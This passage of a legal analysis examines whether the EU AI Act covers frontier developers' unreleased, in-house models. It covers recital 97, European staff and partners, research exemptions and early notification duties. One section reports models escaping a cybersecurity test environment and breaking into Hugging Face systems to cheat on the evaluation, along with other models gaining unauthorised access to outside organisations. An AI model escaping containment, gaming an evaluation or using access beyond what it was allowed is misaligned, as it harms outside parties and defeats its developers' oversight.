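The answer is less clear if the company sells models, because it depends on what "essential for providing" a product means. Such a company might have three in-house models. One checks every customer's request for signs of misuse before the public model answers it. Another is a large model whose answers the company used to train the smaller model it now sells (distillation). The third helps engineers write code. The company could not provide its service in its present form without the misuse checker. The coding model probably only makes the work faster, although this would be harder to argue for a company that had handed most of its programming to such a model.

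The large model used for distillation is the difficult case. The company could delete it without affecting customers, so in that sense it isn't essential for *providing* the product. But the product would not exist in its present form without the large model, which may also have passed some of its faults to the smaller one. The smaller model is on the market, though, and its provider must test it for those faults anyway. Neither recital 97 nor the Commission's example contains a test for choosing between these readings. The choice determines how much of a frontier company's internal research the exception protects, because much of that research improves future products but isn't needed to run current ones.

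Suppose the company has never sold a model, but a pharmaceutical firm in Milan pays it to look for promising drug compounds. The company runs its model and sends the firm a report, without giving it access to the model. Unless the model only edited the report's prose, the internal process is now essential for providing a service to a third party. The exception therefore no longer applies, and the Commission would treat the model as placed on the market. The company could still argue that under Article 3 it supplied a report and not a model. This argument is reasonable, but *Veedfald* weakens it, because in that case using the fluid to provide a service was enough. A consultancy that uses someone else's model to write a report is in a different position, since it is not the model's developer.

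A developer that wants to rely on the exception must not sell the model or its output. This may be difficult, because an unreleased model that is good at mathematics, chip design or finding flaws in software is very valuable to other companies, and a developer without revenue will be tempted to sell the model's output.

Screening job applicants fails the other condition, that the use must not affect people's rights. If the company uses the model to rank candidates for a post in Paris, it affects their rights to equal treatment and to the protection of their personal data, even if the company has no product or the applicants never learn which model ranked them. The company would also have duties for the hiring tool as a high-risk system, regardless of recital 97.

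The resulting duties are out of proportion to the use. On the Commission's reading, if a company uses a model with systemic risk in a single round of hiring, it becomes the provider of a systemic-risk model and owes every duty in Article 55 for that model. It would owe none of those duties for using the model to design a more powerful one. A well-advised company would avoid the duties by buying its hiring software from another supplier.

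It is also unclear how serious an effect on rights has to be. When staff ask a model to summarise their email, it processes personal data, and data protection is a fundamental right in the EU. If that were enough to rule out the exception, hardly any office use would qualify. There is presumably some minimum, such as a decision about a person or a real risk of harm to one, but the Commission's example does not specify it.

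### Companies with and without products

A developer with no product fits the exception better than a company that sells models, because an internal process cannot be essential to a product that does not exist. SSI can have its models write code, run experiments and train successors and still meet the first condition. It then only has to keep the models away from decisions about people. It could also argue that it needs no exception, because it has never placed anything on the market.

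OpenAI or Anthropic would have to assess each of its in-house uses separately, and whether the Act applies could change without anyone at the company making a legal decision. For example, an experimental model that engineers are testing may be checking customers' requests within days. The company would also have to show which products each model supports, which might be impossible for some research models. The Commission could compare the company's answers with documents it already has about the company's other models.

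The Act is therefore most likely to cover the in-house models of companies that the AI Office already supervises, and least likely to cover those of a company the Office knows almost nothing about. This makes sense as product law, because the duties are meant to protect people who depend on a product. It makes less sense when the danger can come from the model itself, as OpenAI found in the summer of 2026.

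### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into part of Hugging Face's infrastructure. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that OpenAI had confirmed the involvement of two models, including its flagship, Sol, and that the models broke in to cheat on the evaluation. OpenAI later wrote in a technical report, quoted by Andrš, that an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the incident".

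Other companies have had similar accidents. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Google disclosed that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three companies during a test, Soares reported in September (*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August, three weeks after its enforcement powers began (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, described these requests to a panel of scientific advisers in October (Constantin 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). One of the topics was security, including whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot escape.

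Virkkunen did not name the recipients. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identified OpenAI and Anthropic as companies under investigation over the hacks. Both had volunteered documents, which the AI Office considered insufficient. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), citing the news site Rapporteur, reports that in November the Commission asked the two companies for more information on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. The Commission has not announced a finding that either company broke the law.

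Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes an unnamed Commission official, who told Euronews that the Commission will not enforce the Act in the testing phase, but that the Act "becomes enforceable" if a model escapes and then affects the EU market. The Commission apparently compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, disagreed. He told Euronews that the Act "very clearly" does not apply to development and testing, and that it would be a stretch to treat an escaped agent as put into service.

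Scannell's reading fits the wording of the Act better. To meet the Article 3 definition, a developer must *supply* a model for distribution or use, and OpenAI did not supply anything to Hugging Face by losing control of a test. The definition of systemic risk includes an impact on the Union market, but that impact determines which class a model belongs to, not whether its developer is a provider. The virus comparison describes the danger well enough, but it would suit a law on laboratories better than the Act, which regulates products.

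The Commission has a stronger argument available, at least against OpenAI, which is already a provider and presumably had Sol on sale in Europe. If the research model came from the same large pre-training run as a model on sale there, the Commission would regard the two as one model, already on the market, whose provider must manage its risks throughout its life. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Act did require OpenAI to report the incident, which the company had disclosed to the AI Office, but warns that future incidents may fall outside the duty. An incident involving only an in-house model unrelated to any on the market would be a likely example.

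For such a model, the Commission would have to argue under recital 97 that the accident affected the rights of natural persons. Hugging Face is a company, so damage to its systems is not enough. Euronews reported that the incident also affected customers in the EU. If an intruder obtains personal data about people among those customers, this affects their rights to privacy and data protection, even if the intruder is software that nobody told to attack them.

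It is harder to say whether an accident counts. A company can argue that the condition concerns the purpose of an internal process. On that reading, hiring affects people's rights by its nature, while a security test inside a sealed environment does not, even if it goes wrong. The Commission can reply that the condition concerns effects and does not mention purpose, and that a test that ends on another company's servers is no longer a purely internal process in any ordinary sense.

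If purpose determines whether the exception applies, a company could keep it even after its model had harmed thousands of people. If actual effects determine this, a company could learn only after an accident that it should have assessed the model's risks beforehand. A reading based on foreseeable effects would avoid both results, and it has some support in the definition of systemic risk, which covers "reasonably foreseeable" harm as well as actual harm. But a developer that tests a model's hacking skills could then lose the exception before anything went wrong, because it could foresee what an escape might do to outsiders. This reading would leave little of the exception for the most capable models, and the word "always" in recital 97 leads to roughly the same result.

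Even then, the Commission would have to show that the model was on the market. Its ninth example would be enough if a court followed it. Under the recital, the Commission would still need to show that the developer had put a system into service, and a model that has only run in a test environment is unlikely to count as one. The case would be much stronger if the developer's staff in the Union had also been using the model for their daily work. If a developer with no products had an unreleased model that escaped from a test and exposed the data of people in Europe, its liability under the chapter on models might therefore depend on whether its engineers had also used the model to write code.

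## Developers with staff or partners in Europe

A developer that offers its model to no customers may still have links to Europe, such as engineers in Dublin, a research agreement with a university in Leuven, rented servers in Finland or a shareholder in Paris. Most of these links either have no effect under the Act or trigger only its rules for AI systems, which impose few obligations on an in-house research tool. The systemic-risk duties apply only if the developer supplies the model itself to someone in the Union, or if a court accepts the disputed argument based on recital 97.

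### Engineers in Dublin

Suppose an American developer builds an assistant on an unreleased model and gives it to all its engineers, forty of whom work in Dublin. Under Article 3(11), a company puts a system into service if it supplies the system "for own use in the Union for its intended purpose". The developer seems to meet this definition once the Dublin engineers start using the assistant. An in-house tool may lack the instructions and sales material that Article 3(12) uses to identify an intended purpose. But Pistillo sensibly suggests that if the developer meant its staff to use the system, staff use is its intended purpose. The developer is therefore the system's provider.

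The system also has a deployer, since somebody is using it under their own authority. Article 2(1)(b) applies the Act to deployers that "have their place of establishment or are located within the Union". An engineer at work uses the assistant under her employer's authority, so individual employees in the EU seem unlikely to count as deployers, although Pistillo thinks they might. If the employer has a branch in Dublin, it is a deployer established in the Union. If it employs its European staff through an Irish subsidiary, as many American companies do, the subsidiary is the deployer.

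The case is harder when a company's only European link is one engineer working from home in Lisbon. The company has no establishment there, and it is hard to argue that a company is located wherever its employees live. It would probably still be the system's provider, because the engineer uses the system in the Union.

A parent company that lets its Irish subsidiary use a model has arguably made, in the course of business, the kind of agreement between two legal persons that the Blue Guide counts as supply. On a literal reading, this would place the model on the Union market even if nobody outside the group has had access to it. The Act's definitions of supply do not mention corporate groups. A court would probably treat the group as one company here, since the exception for purely internal processes in recital 97 should hardly depend on which company in the group employs the staff. A cautious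 developer could still avoid the argument by employing its European staff directly.

### Where a use takes place

Pistillo notes that it is still unclear how to interpret "in the Union" in the definition of putting into service and "on the Union market" in the definition that applies to models. A company's own use could be in the Union because the person using the system is there, the computers running it are there, or its results have effects there.

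The person's location is the best test of where a system is used. The Blue Guide links putting into service to the end user's first use within the Union, which suggests a person and not a machine. A test based on the computer's location would have odd results, because an engineer in California would be using a system in the Union whenever the company's software sent her request to Finland, and would stop when the traffic moved to Oregon. A test based on effects would leave Article 2(1)(c) with little purpose, because that provision already covers output that people use in the Union.

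The person's location is a less useful test when AI agents run unattended. A developer might have thousands of agents running experiments in a Finnish data centre while everyone who instructs them or reads their results is in California. Under this test the user is the company, which is in California, but a regulator could reasonably answer that the work is happening in Finland. The Act has no rule for this situation, which its drafters probably did not imagine.

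The European Commission's ninth example, on internal use of a model, covers processes that affect people's rights "in the Union". Grammatically, "in the Union" describes the people affected. The example therefore applies if recruiters in California use the model to rank applicants who live in Lyon, even if the company has no European office, but not if a recruiter in Dublin ranks applicants who live in Texas.

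The other half of the example, on processes essential to a product or service for third parties, has no geographical limit. The product or service must presumably be one that the company provides in the Union, because Article 3(9) requires a supply on the Union market. Taken literally, the example would also cover an American company that uses a model to check customers' requests for a service sold only in the United States, which the Commission can hardly mean.

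### Results sent to European staff

A company that runs its AI system abroad may still come under Article 2(1)(c), which covers output used in the Union. Pistillo gives the example of a foreign developer that uses an in-house system abroad to speed up its AI research, then shares the results with staff in Europe, who use them. This could happen every day in a company with one shared code base. An agent in San Francisco might rewrite a training script overnight, and an engineer in Dublin might run it in the morning.

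Article 2(1)(c) applies more clearly to deployers than to providers. A deployer is anyone who uses a system under its own authority, in any country, so a developer that uses its own system only in California is a deployer. It is not obviously a provider, because a provider must have placed the system on the market or put it into service, and the definitions of both terms refer to the Union. A court might read the definition of a provider more broadly, because otherwise Article 2(1)(c) would cover few foreign providers that Article 2(1)(a) does not already cover.

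The provision's reach is uncertain. The law firm Slaughter and May says that the boundary between intended use in the EU and incidental use further downstream is unclear, and that a provider may be unable to control an output after it leaves the platform. Recital 22 refers to output *intended* for use in the Union, but the article does not contain that word. If intention matters, sending a script to the Dublin office is enough for the provision to apply, while publishing a paper in California that some Europeans later read probably isn't.

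This uncertainty has limited consequences for unreleased models. However much output reaches Dublin, Article 2(1)(c) triggers only the Act's rules for AI systems, and the model is still not placed on the EU market.

### What the Act requires of an in-house system

Some of those rules apply whatever the system is for. Article 5 bans certain practices, and most of the bans cover putting a system into service and using it as well as selling it. For example, the Act prohibits systems that infer emotions in the workplace, except for medical or safety reasons, so a developer may not use its model to infer from webcam footage whether its Dublin staff are bored.

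The bans that the EU legislature added in 2026, which have applied since 2 December, could affect systems that AI laboratories use only internally. They concern realistic intimate images, video or audio of identifiable people without their consent, and child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks them by putting into service a system that is intended to make such material, or one that lacks adequate safeguards and has such material as a foreseeable and reproducible result. Developers often keep research versions of their models without the training that makes public versions refuse requests. An unfiltered image generator that staff in Dublin can use might therefore be illegal even if none of them misuses it. The recitals of the amending regulation leave providers free to develop the technical capability, and protect legitimate testing for child abuse material, so the risk arises mainly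 when a laboratory moves from testing the generator to using it.

Article 4, on AI literacy, applies to every provider and deployer. Before the amendment, they had to ensure, as far as they could, that staff who work with AI had a sufficient level of literacy. According to Osborne Clarke's comparison of the old and current texts, they now only have to take measures to help staff develop it, without guaranteeing that any individual reaches a particular level. The legislature explained that the stricter duty did not suit every company and burdened smaller ones. A frontier laboratory could probably comply by running a training course.

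The demanding rules apply to high-risk uses, which in employment include choosing between applicants, deciding on promotion or dismissal, and monitoring workers' performance. A developer that builds such a tool for its Dublin office will have to manage the tool's risks, document it, allow for human oversight and, as an employer, tell its workers about it. The 2026 amendment postponed these rules to 2 December 2027, according to Marcelin's *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service.

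None of this has much to do with catastrophic risk. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, says the Act regulates by risk and use case, not by technical architecture. That is right for systems, and it explains why the rules for them mostly miss catastrophic risk. The list of high-risk uses does not include designing a more powerful successor model or looking for flaws in other people's software. A developer whose Dublin staff use an assistant for either purpose must give them some training and avoid the banned practices. The rules for systems do not require the developer to test whether the assistant could help someone make a weapon, or to protect the underlying model from theft. To impose those duties, a regulator has to show that the model is on the market.

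### Partners who get access

A developer that works with an outside partner can't rely on the argument that a company cannot supply a model to itself, because the partner is a separate person. The outcome depends on whether the partner gets a right to use the model, and for what purpose. In most of the cases below, the developer's best defence is the Blue Guide's exclusion for units transferred for testing while still at the stage of manufacture. That exclusion applies only if the partner is testing the product, not just using it early.

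A company might give a university in Leuven free access to its model for joint research. The university's non-profit status makes little difference, because the test in Article 3(10) is whether the model is supplied in the course of a commercial activity, and the supplier is a company. The absence of a fee makes no difference. If the researchers study the model itself, for example to find out why it makes certain mistakes, they are helping to develop it, and the exclusion for testing should cover their access. The developer has probably supplied the model on the Union market if the university's chemists use it to design catalysts, because they are using a finished tool.

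Many collaborations will do both. The definition sets no minimum number of users, though the developer could argue that a few academics under a research agreement are not a market in any ordinary sense, and a court might sympathise. The developer and its partner could also build a model together, but joint development alone does not make either a provider.

A pilot at a company is much more likely to be a supply. Suppose an insurer in Munich tries the model for three months, free of charge and under a confidentiality agreement. The trial can be a supply even though it is free and confidential. If the insurer runs the model on invented claims to see how well it works, the developer can still call this testing. But once the model helps decide real claims, the insurer is using it in its business.

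The Act provides for trials in real conditions, but only for systems. Under Article 3(57), temporary testing of a system outside the laboratory does not count as placing it on the market or putting it into service if the testing meets the conditions in Article 57 or 60. The definition does not mention models. The insurer's claims tool could therefore still be in testing, legally, while the model inside it was already on the market. That result is awkward, and a court might extend the exception to the model, but the text offers little support for doing so.

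The exclusion fits outside safety testers better than any other partner. A firm in Berlin that tries to make the model misbehave, and reports what it finds to the developer, is working on the product before its release. It gets access to the model in order to serve the developer, which is nearly the reverse of an ordinary supply. There is also a practical reason to read the definition this way. If hiring a European tester made a developer a provider, developers would hire testers elsewhere or do without them. This analysis would change if the firm kept its access afterwards and used the model to check its own clients' software.

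Storing the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) with a cloud company in Frankfurt is probably not a supply, as long as the cloud company is not allowed to run the model for its own purposes. The result would be different if the company offered the model in its own catalogue or accepted access to the model as part of its payment.

A French bank could own a third of a developer without any model reaching the Union market, as long as the bank had no access to the developer's models. If the investment agreement also promised the bank early use of the model, the bank would be a customer too, and the developer would become a provider when it opened the bank's user account.

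### Claude Mythos and selective release

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model with far-reaching hacking abilities. Anthropic gave a preview to selected organisations so that they could fix their software before a wider release. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*, twelve American technology companies were the core members of this programme, Project Glasswing, and about forty organisations that Anthropic did not name also had access. Politico contacted eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe. Only Germany's confirmed talks with Anthropic, and it could not test the model.

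Whether the preview was on the Union market depended on facts that only Anthropic and its partners knew. Any of the forty unnamed organisations could have been European. Amazon and Microsoft, which were among the named partners, have large European operations. The preview had users established in the Union if Anthropic's terms allowed these companies' European subsidiaries to use it, but it may have had none if the terms limited access to the United States.

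Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesman, said that the Code of Practice, which Anthropic had signed, required the company to deal with risks from a service "that may or may not be offered in Europe", according to Mobile World Live's *Anthropic talks AI models with European Commission* (2026). In early May the economy commissioner, Valdis Dombrovskis, told reporters that the Commission was assessing the implications under EU policies and legislation. Brice and Strupczewski (2026) reported this for Reuters and added that no European bank had access. Two days later Lucilla Sioli, the director of the AI Office, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic would come under her office's jurisdiction from August to operate in the EU. LaCasse, in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, also reports that she hoped Anthropic would follow the Code if and when it released Mythos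 to the general public.

None of these officials said that Mythos was already on the Union market. Regnier's argument goes furthest, but its basis is weak because a voluntary code cannot widen the Act's definition of a provider. The Code may still bind Anthropic politically. In *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, the law firm CMS asks whether the EU had any remit over the model at all, and notes that the Code's risk assessment is due before a signatory places a model on the EU market. The Commission could also have designated Mythos as a systemic-risk model, but Schaefer (2026) reported in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* that it had not done so as of 12 May. A designation would have settled what kind of model Mythos was, but not whether it was on the market.

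CMS also mentions Article 2(1)(c), which could apply if a Glasswing partner used Mythos to repair software on phones it sells in Europe. People in the Union would then be using the system's output. But only the Act's rules for AI systems would apply, and finding bugs is not a high-risk use.

The position changed once European organisations began to get access. On 1 June, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would join Project Glasswing. Constantin's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (2026) reported that an American export order cut ENISA off later that month, while some early testers, including Cisco, kept the preview. ENISA got access to a later version, Mythos 5, about three months after selected partners had received it, according to Euronews' *The EU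 got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026).

ENISA has its headquarters in Athens, so by September Anthropic had agreed to let a body established in the Union use Mythos. The company could argue that ENISA was testing a product before its wider release. That argument would be good if ENISA only assessed the model, but weaker if the agency used it to find and repair flaws, as the Glasswing companies did, because a product that dozens of organisations use in their daily work is hard to describe as still at the stage of manufacture. Giving a Union body access for such work probably places a model on the Union market. A court would have good reason to treat access for official inspection differently, since otherwise a developer would become a provider by cooperating with the authorities and could avoid that status by refusing.

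OpenAI's decision in May is easier to classify. According to Schaefer, the company was sharing its restricted cybersecurity model, ChatGPT 5.5-Cyber, with European businesses and governments as well as the AI Office. Letting a business in the Union use a model counts as supplying it, even if the public never gets access.

The Commission has not clarified its own reading. On 11 September Regnier told reporters that the Act was fully enforced and that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. But the Commission would not comment on which versions were available in the EU, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), which cites the German news site heise. For a developer that wants to stay outside the chapter on models, the safest assumption is that one European user is enough to bring it under that chapter.

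### Headquarters and data centres

A provider's location does not matter under the Act, so American companies cannot escape it by staying in America, nor does a company become a model provider by being European. Article 2 uses place of establishment to determine which deployers of AI systems the Act covers, but it has no category for companies that only develop models.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, founded AMI Labs in Paris to build world models, which learn from video and other sensor data to predict how their surroundings will change. The company began with long-term research and no product. As long as such a company supplies no model on the Union market, being based in Paris does not bring it under the chapter on models, however large its training runs are. But its staff are in the Union, so the rules for systems cover any AI systems they use at work. A French developer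 would find this harder to dispute than an American one, because it is plainly established in the Union.

A world model that only predicts the next state of a robot's surroundings would fail the Commission's rough test for a general-purpose model, even if its training used more than 10^25 operations, because it generates neither language nor pictures from text. The guidelines list a model trained specifically to simulate physical systems as an example outside the definition. But the test is only indicative, and a world model that could competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks would still be a general-purpose model. AMI's method therefore does not guarantee that its models will stay outside the chapter if it ever releases them.

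A data centre in the Union has even less bearing than a headquarters there on whether the Act applies, since a developer can train a systemic-risk model in Finland and store it there without supplying it to anyone. If the developer is not a provider, Article 55 does not require it to protect the model's physical infrastructure, even though that infrastructure is in the Union.

The table gives the most likely reading for each link. "Model duties" means the duties in Article 53 and, for a systemic-risk model, Article 55. Recital 97 could add model duties for a developer with staff in Europe if a court accepted the argument for covering in-house use.

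| Link to Europe | Provision engaged | Duties that follow | Confidence in the reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff in a European office use an in-house system | Articles 2(1)(a), 2(1)(b) and 3(11) | Bans and staff literacy; high-risk rules for uses such as hiring from December 2027 | High; lower for a single remote worker |
| Staff in Europe use results from a system run abroad | Article 2(1)(c) | System duties, mainly those of a deployer | Fairly high for results sent on purpose |
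| A European subsidiary uses the parent's model | Article 3(10) | No model duties if the group counts as one company | Medium |
| A university studies the model to help develop it | Article 3(10), with the Blue Guide's exclusion for testing | None for the model | Medium |
| A university uses the model as a research tool | Articles 3(9) and 3(10) | Model duties | Medium |
| A company pilots the model on real work | Articles 3(9) and 3(10) | Model duties | High |
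| A safety tester examines the model for the developer | Article 3(10), with the exclusion for testing | None for the model | Fairly high |
| A cloud company stores the weights | None, without a right to use the model | None for the model | High |
| An investor has no access | None | None | Very high |
| A few selected organisations in the Union use the model | Articles 3(9) and 3(10) | Model duties | High for businesses; medium for public agencies |
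| The developer has its headquarters in the Union | Article 2(1)(b), for systems it uses | System duties only | High |
| The developer has a data centre in the Union | None by itself | None for the model | High for models; medium for systems that run without a human user |

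## Research exemptions and duties during training

A developer with staff or partners in Europe may still be able to keep its AI outside the Act by showing that the AI is for research. Article 2(6) exempts AI developed and used only for scientific research. Article 2(8) exempts work on a system or model before it is put into service or placed on the market, and the definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63) excludes models still in development. But Article 52 can require a provider to notify the Commission of a model before training ends, and the Commission treats a model's lifecycle as beginning when its main training run starts.

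### Scientific and product-oriented research

Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and models, and their output, from the Act if their developer made them and put them into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". The developer must have built the model only for research and must use it only for research. Recital 109 is looser, since it mentions people who "develop or use" models for science, but as Pistillo points out, a recital cannot override the article.

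The article also refers to models "put into service", although the Act defines that phrase only for systems. One could reasonably argue from this that the Act covers in-house models, since models put into service for science would otherwise need no exemption. However, the article deals with systems and models in one phrase, and legislatures often write exemptions they don't strictly need.

Recital 25 contrasts scientific research with "product-oriented" research. The Act does not apply to product-oriented research until the resulting system or model is put into service or placed on the market. The recital adds that any other AI system a company uses for research remains subject to the Act, unless the company made it solely for science.

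The Act defines neither kind of research. The EU's chemicals regulation, REACH, does define two kinds, and Pistillo uses those definitions as a guide to the AI Act. REACH is an exception to the claim in Wyber (2026), *What Counts as Scientific Research?*, that no EU law currently defines research in its operative provisions. Under REACH, scientific research means experiments, analysis or chemical research under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year. Product and process orientated research is scientific development related to a product or to the further development of a substance. The European Chemicals Agency's examples include scaling up a production process in a pilot plant and investigating what a substance could be used for.

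Pistillo takes two criteria from this, scale and purpose. On his reading, scientific AI research happens under controlled conditions and at laboratory scale, and does not aim to improve AI capabilities, products or the way a company trains its models. One of his examples is "model organisms", which researchers deliberately train to have a fault, such as a hidden objective, so that they can study it. Another is a model that Google DeepMind and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute built to simulate how a fruit fly walks and flies. He would count training methods that fix weaknesses in current systems or use chips more efficiently as product-oriented.

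He is careful not to overstate the analogy. Some pure science is done on an enormous scale, such as the work at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, and the EU's data protection rules treat scientific research as a broad category that includes applied and privately funded work. Purpose is also an unreliable guide by itself, since a learning method discovered out of curiosity may become the basis of the next commercial model.

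The comparison with REACH has two further difficulties. A limit in tonnes makes sense for chemicals because their danger grows with quantity. The nearest equivalent for a model is training compute, and the AI Act sets no compute limit for research. REACH is also more lenient toward product research than the comparison suggests. Under its Article 9, a company doing product-oriented research can leave a substance unregistered for five years if it notifies the agency. Because this exemption depends on notification, it is closer to the AI Act's rules on training than to its Article 2(6).

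### A laboratory with one planned product

Judged by purpose, a company like SSI, which plans to build a superintelligence and sell nothing before it, would have a weak claim to a research exemption. SSI describes its goal as a product, and investors have paid billions for a share in the company. Every model it trains on the way is a step towards that product, so on Pistillo's reading its work is product-oriented, however fundamental the science.

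The article requires science to be the *sole* purpose, which is very hard to reconcile with a business plan that ends in a product. The company could answer that its product is years away and its current work is basic research. The Act does not specify how close a product has to be, and many scientists hope that someone will eventually make money from their results.

The scale of the company's training run also weighs against treating it as exempt research. A run that passes 10^25 operations takes thousands of chips and weeks of work, which in chemistry would look like full-scale production. The company might still argue that its conditions are controlled, though this has become harder to argue since OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment. Scale shouldn't decide the matter alone, since research can be done on a very large scale, as it is at the Large Hadron Collider, but here scale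 and purpose both weigh against the exemption.

Such a company could still benefit from the exemption, because it applies to each system or model separately. A small model that researchers have trained to lie, and use only to test ways of detecting lies, could qualify even if the company makes its money from products, but the general assistant that engineers use for code, email and experiments could not. Pistillo identifies a case in between, where a company puts a general model inside a system built purely for science. Since the article refers to systems *or* models, the system might be exempt while the model is not.

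A non-profit laboratory that publishes everything would have a better claim to a research exemption. *The Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (Veale and Quintais, 2026) lists non-commercial models among the areas where the scope of the Act's model rules may create loopholes. The paper doesn't examine the rules on systemic risk, but a non-commercial laboratory can still train a very dangerous model.

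Losing the exemption matters little to a developer that releases nothing, since the ordinary rules for models apply only to providers. The exemption would help such a developer mainly in two ways. It would free a research tool in the Dublin office from the rules for systems, such as the bans and the duty to train staff. It would also defeat the argument from recital 97 that in-house use can amount to placing a model on the market, because an exemption in an article prevails over a recital.

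The Commission has done little to clarify the exemption. Its 2025 guidelines on banned practices discuss research briefly, and only in connection with those bans. In January 2026 Interoperable Europe, a Commission website, announced guidance on high-risk systems, transparency and incident reporting, and mentioned that stakeholders also wanted more detail on how to use the research exemptions. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, was still asking the Commission in September to explain how it reads the exemption for testing (MLex, 2026), so the Commission had presumably published nothing on that point by then.

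In November 2025 the Commission proposed adding a definition of scientific research to the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, that would allow research to serve a commercial interest as well. Wyber writes that such a definition could become a reference point for other EU laws. A laboratory could cite it, but Article 2(6) of the AI Act would still require scientific research and development to be the "sole" purpose.

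### Development before release

Under Article 2(8), the Act does not apply to research, testing or development "regarding AI systems or AI models" before those systems or models are put into service or placed on the market. Pistillo sees no conflict between this exemption and the rest of the Act, since it only confirms that the duties begin later. He leaves open whether the exemption covers the whole process of building a model, from early experiments through pre-training to fine-tuning, or only part of it.

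When a company uses one in-house model to build another, the exemption for development covers its work on the new model but not its use of the old one. The company could claim that running the old model is part of developing the new one, but under recital 25, other systems used in research remain subject to the Act. The rules for systems therefore apply to the old model if it is in service in the Union.

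The last sentence of Article 2(8) excludes testing in real-world conditions from the exemption. MLex notes that it is unclear how this applies to a model that escapes from a test. The definition of such testing in Article 3(57) does not fit an escape well, because it describes a trial of a system to collect reliable data, and OpenAI was not running a trial on Hugging Face. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told MLex that the Act cannot leave a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent starts operating in the real world. That is a good reason to read the exemption narrowly, but a narrow reading does not place the model on the market, so it creates no duty by itself.

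The Commission told MLex that internal use of a model, such as this testing, might count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. Lagodinsky replied that this did not provide enough legal certainty, and that the Act would need updating if the exemption were that broad. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the AI Office could open formal proceedings over the escapes that month or in January (Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*). The AI Office would find it difficult to pursue such a case without taking a position on Article 2(8), so a clearer answer may come soon.

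The exclusion in Article 3(63) goes further, because it changes the definition of a general-purpose model to leave out models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Recital 97 is narrower and covers only models whose sole purpose is research, development and prototyping. If a developer uses an unreleased model both for research and to answer its staff's legal questions, the model would be a general-purpose model under the recital's wording, but the developer could argue that under the article's wording the research use is enough to exclude it.

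The word "before" is also a problem because a model that will never reach the market is not obviously in a period before it does. A strict reader could therefore say that the exclusion covers future products but not permanent in-house models. That result would be strange and have little effect, since the model would then be a general-purpose model that nobody has placed on the market. A Chinese legal commentary, Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), attributes the gap to the legislature picturing a model as a finished, static object. That seems a fair description of the definitions, but less so of the notification rules.

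### The two-week deadline

Under Article 52(1), a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the test for high-impact capabilities "or it becomes known that it will be met". According to Recital 112, companies allocate computing resources before training, so they can know in advance that a model will pass the threshold.

Read literally, the exclusion in Article 3(63) would defeat this rule. A model in training is in development and not yet on the market, so it would not be a general-purpose model, and its developer would have nothing to notify. The early deadline could apply only when a provider was further training a model already on the market. Recital 112 rules out such a narrow role because it describes notification before training ends as the normal case. A court therefore could not apply the exclusion, at least where a developer is training a future product.

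Article 55 requires providers to assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as from its release and use. Recital 114 calls for evaluations, particularly before the model first reaches the market. A provider can't meet that expectation if its duties begin only at release.

The European Commission's guidelines define when duties apply during training by using the concept of a model's lifecycle, drawn from recitals 114 and 115. The lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, and smaller experimental runs before it do not count. From then on, a provider must assess and reduce systemic risks continuously, with more thorough checks at regular intervals and before key decisions. It must also apply its copyright policy, keep its documentation up to date and, where appropriate, protect the model and its physical infrastructure. The lifecycle determines only how far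 back a provider's duties reach, not whether a developer is a provider.

### A 90-day training run

The guidelines offer two ways of estimating training compute. One starts from the model's size and the amount of its training data. The other starts from the hardware, and multiplies the number of chips *N*, the running time in seconds *L*, the peak speed of each chip *H* and the share of that speed that the company achieves in practice *U*. For a company that plans to run 20,000 chips for 90 days, each with a peak of 10^15 operations per second and 40% utilisation, the sum is

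C = N × L × H × U = 20,000 × 7.776 × 10^6 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 6.2 × 10^25 operations.

The cluster performs 8 × 10^18 operations a second, so it reaches 10^25 after

10^25 ÷ (8 × 10^18) = 1.25 × 10^6 seconds,

or about 14.5 days, on day 15 of the run.

The company can calculate before training that the run will pass the threshold on day 15, since every number in the formula is in its plan. The Commission allows an error of 30% in the estimate, but even if the company's estimate were 30% too high, the run would perform 4.4 × 10^25 operations and pass the threshold on day 21. If management approves the plan on 1 March and the run starts on 1 May, the company passes the threshold on 15 May. The Commission would expect the notification by 15 March, two months earlier and before the model exists.

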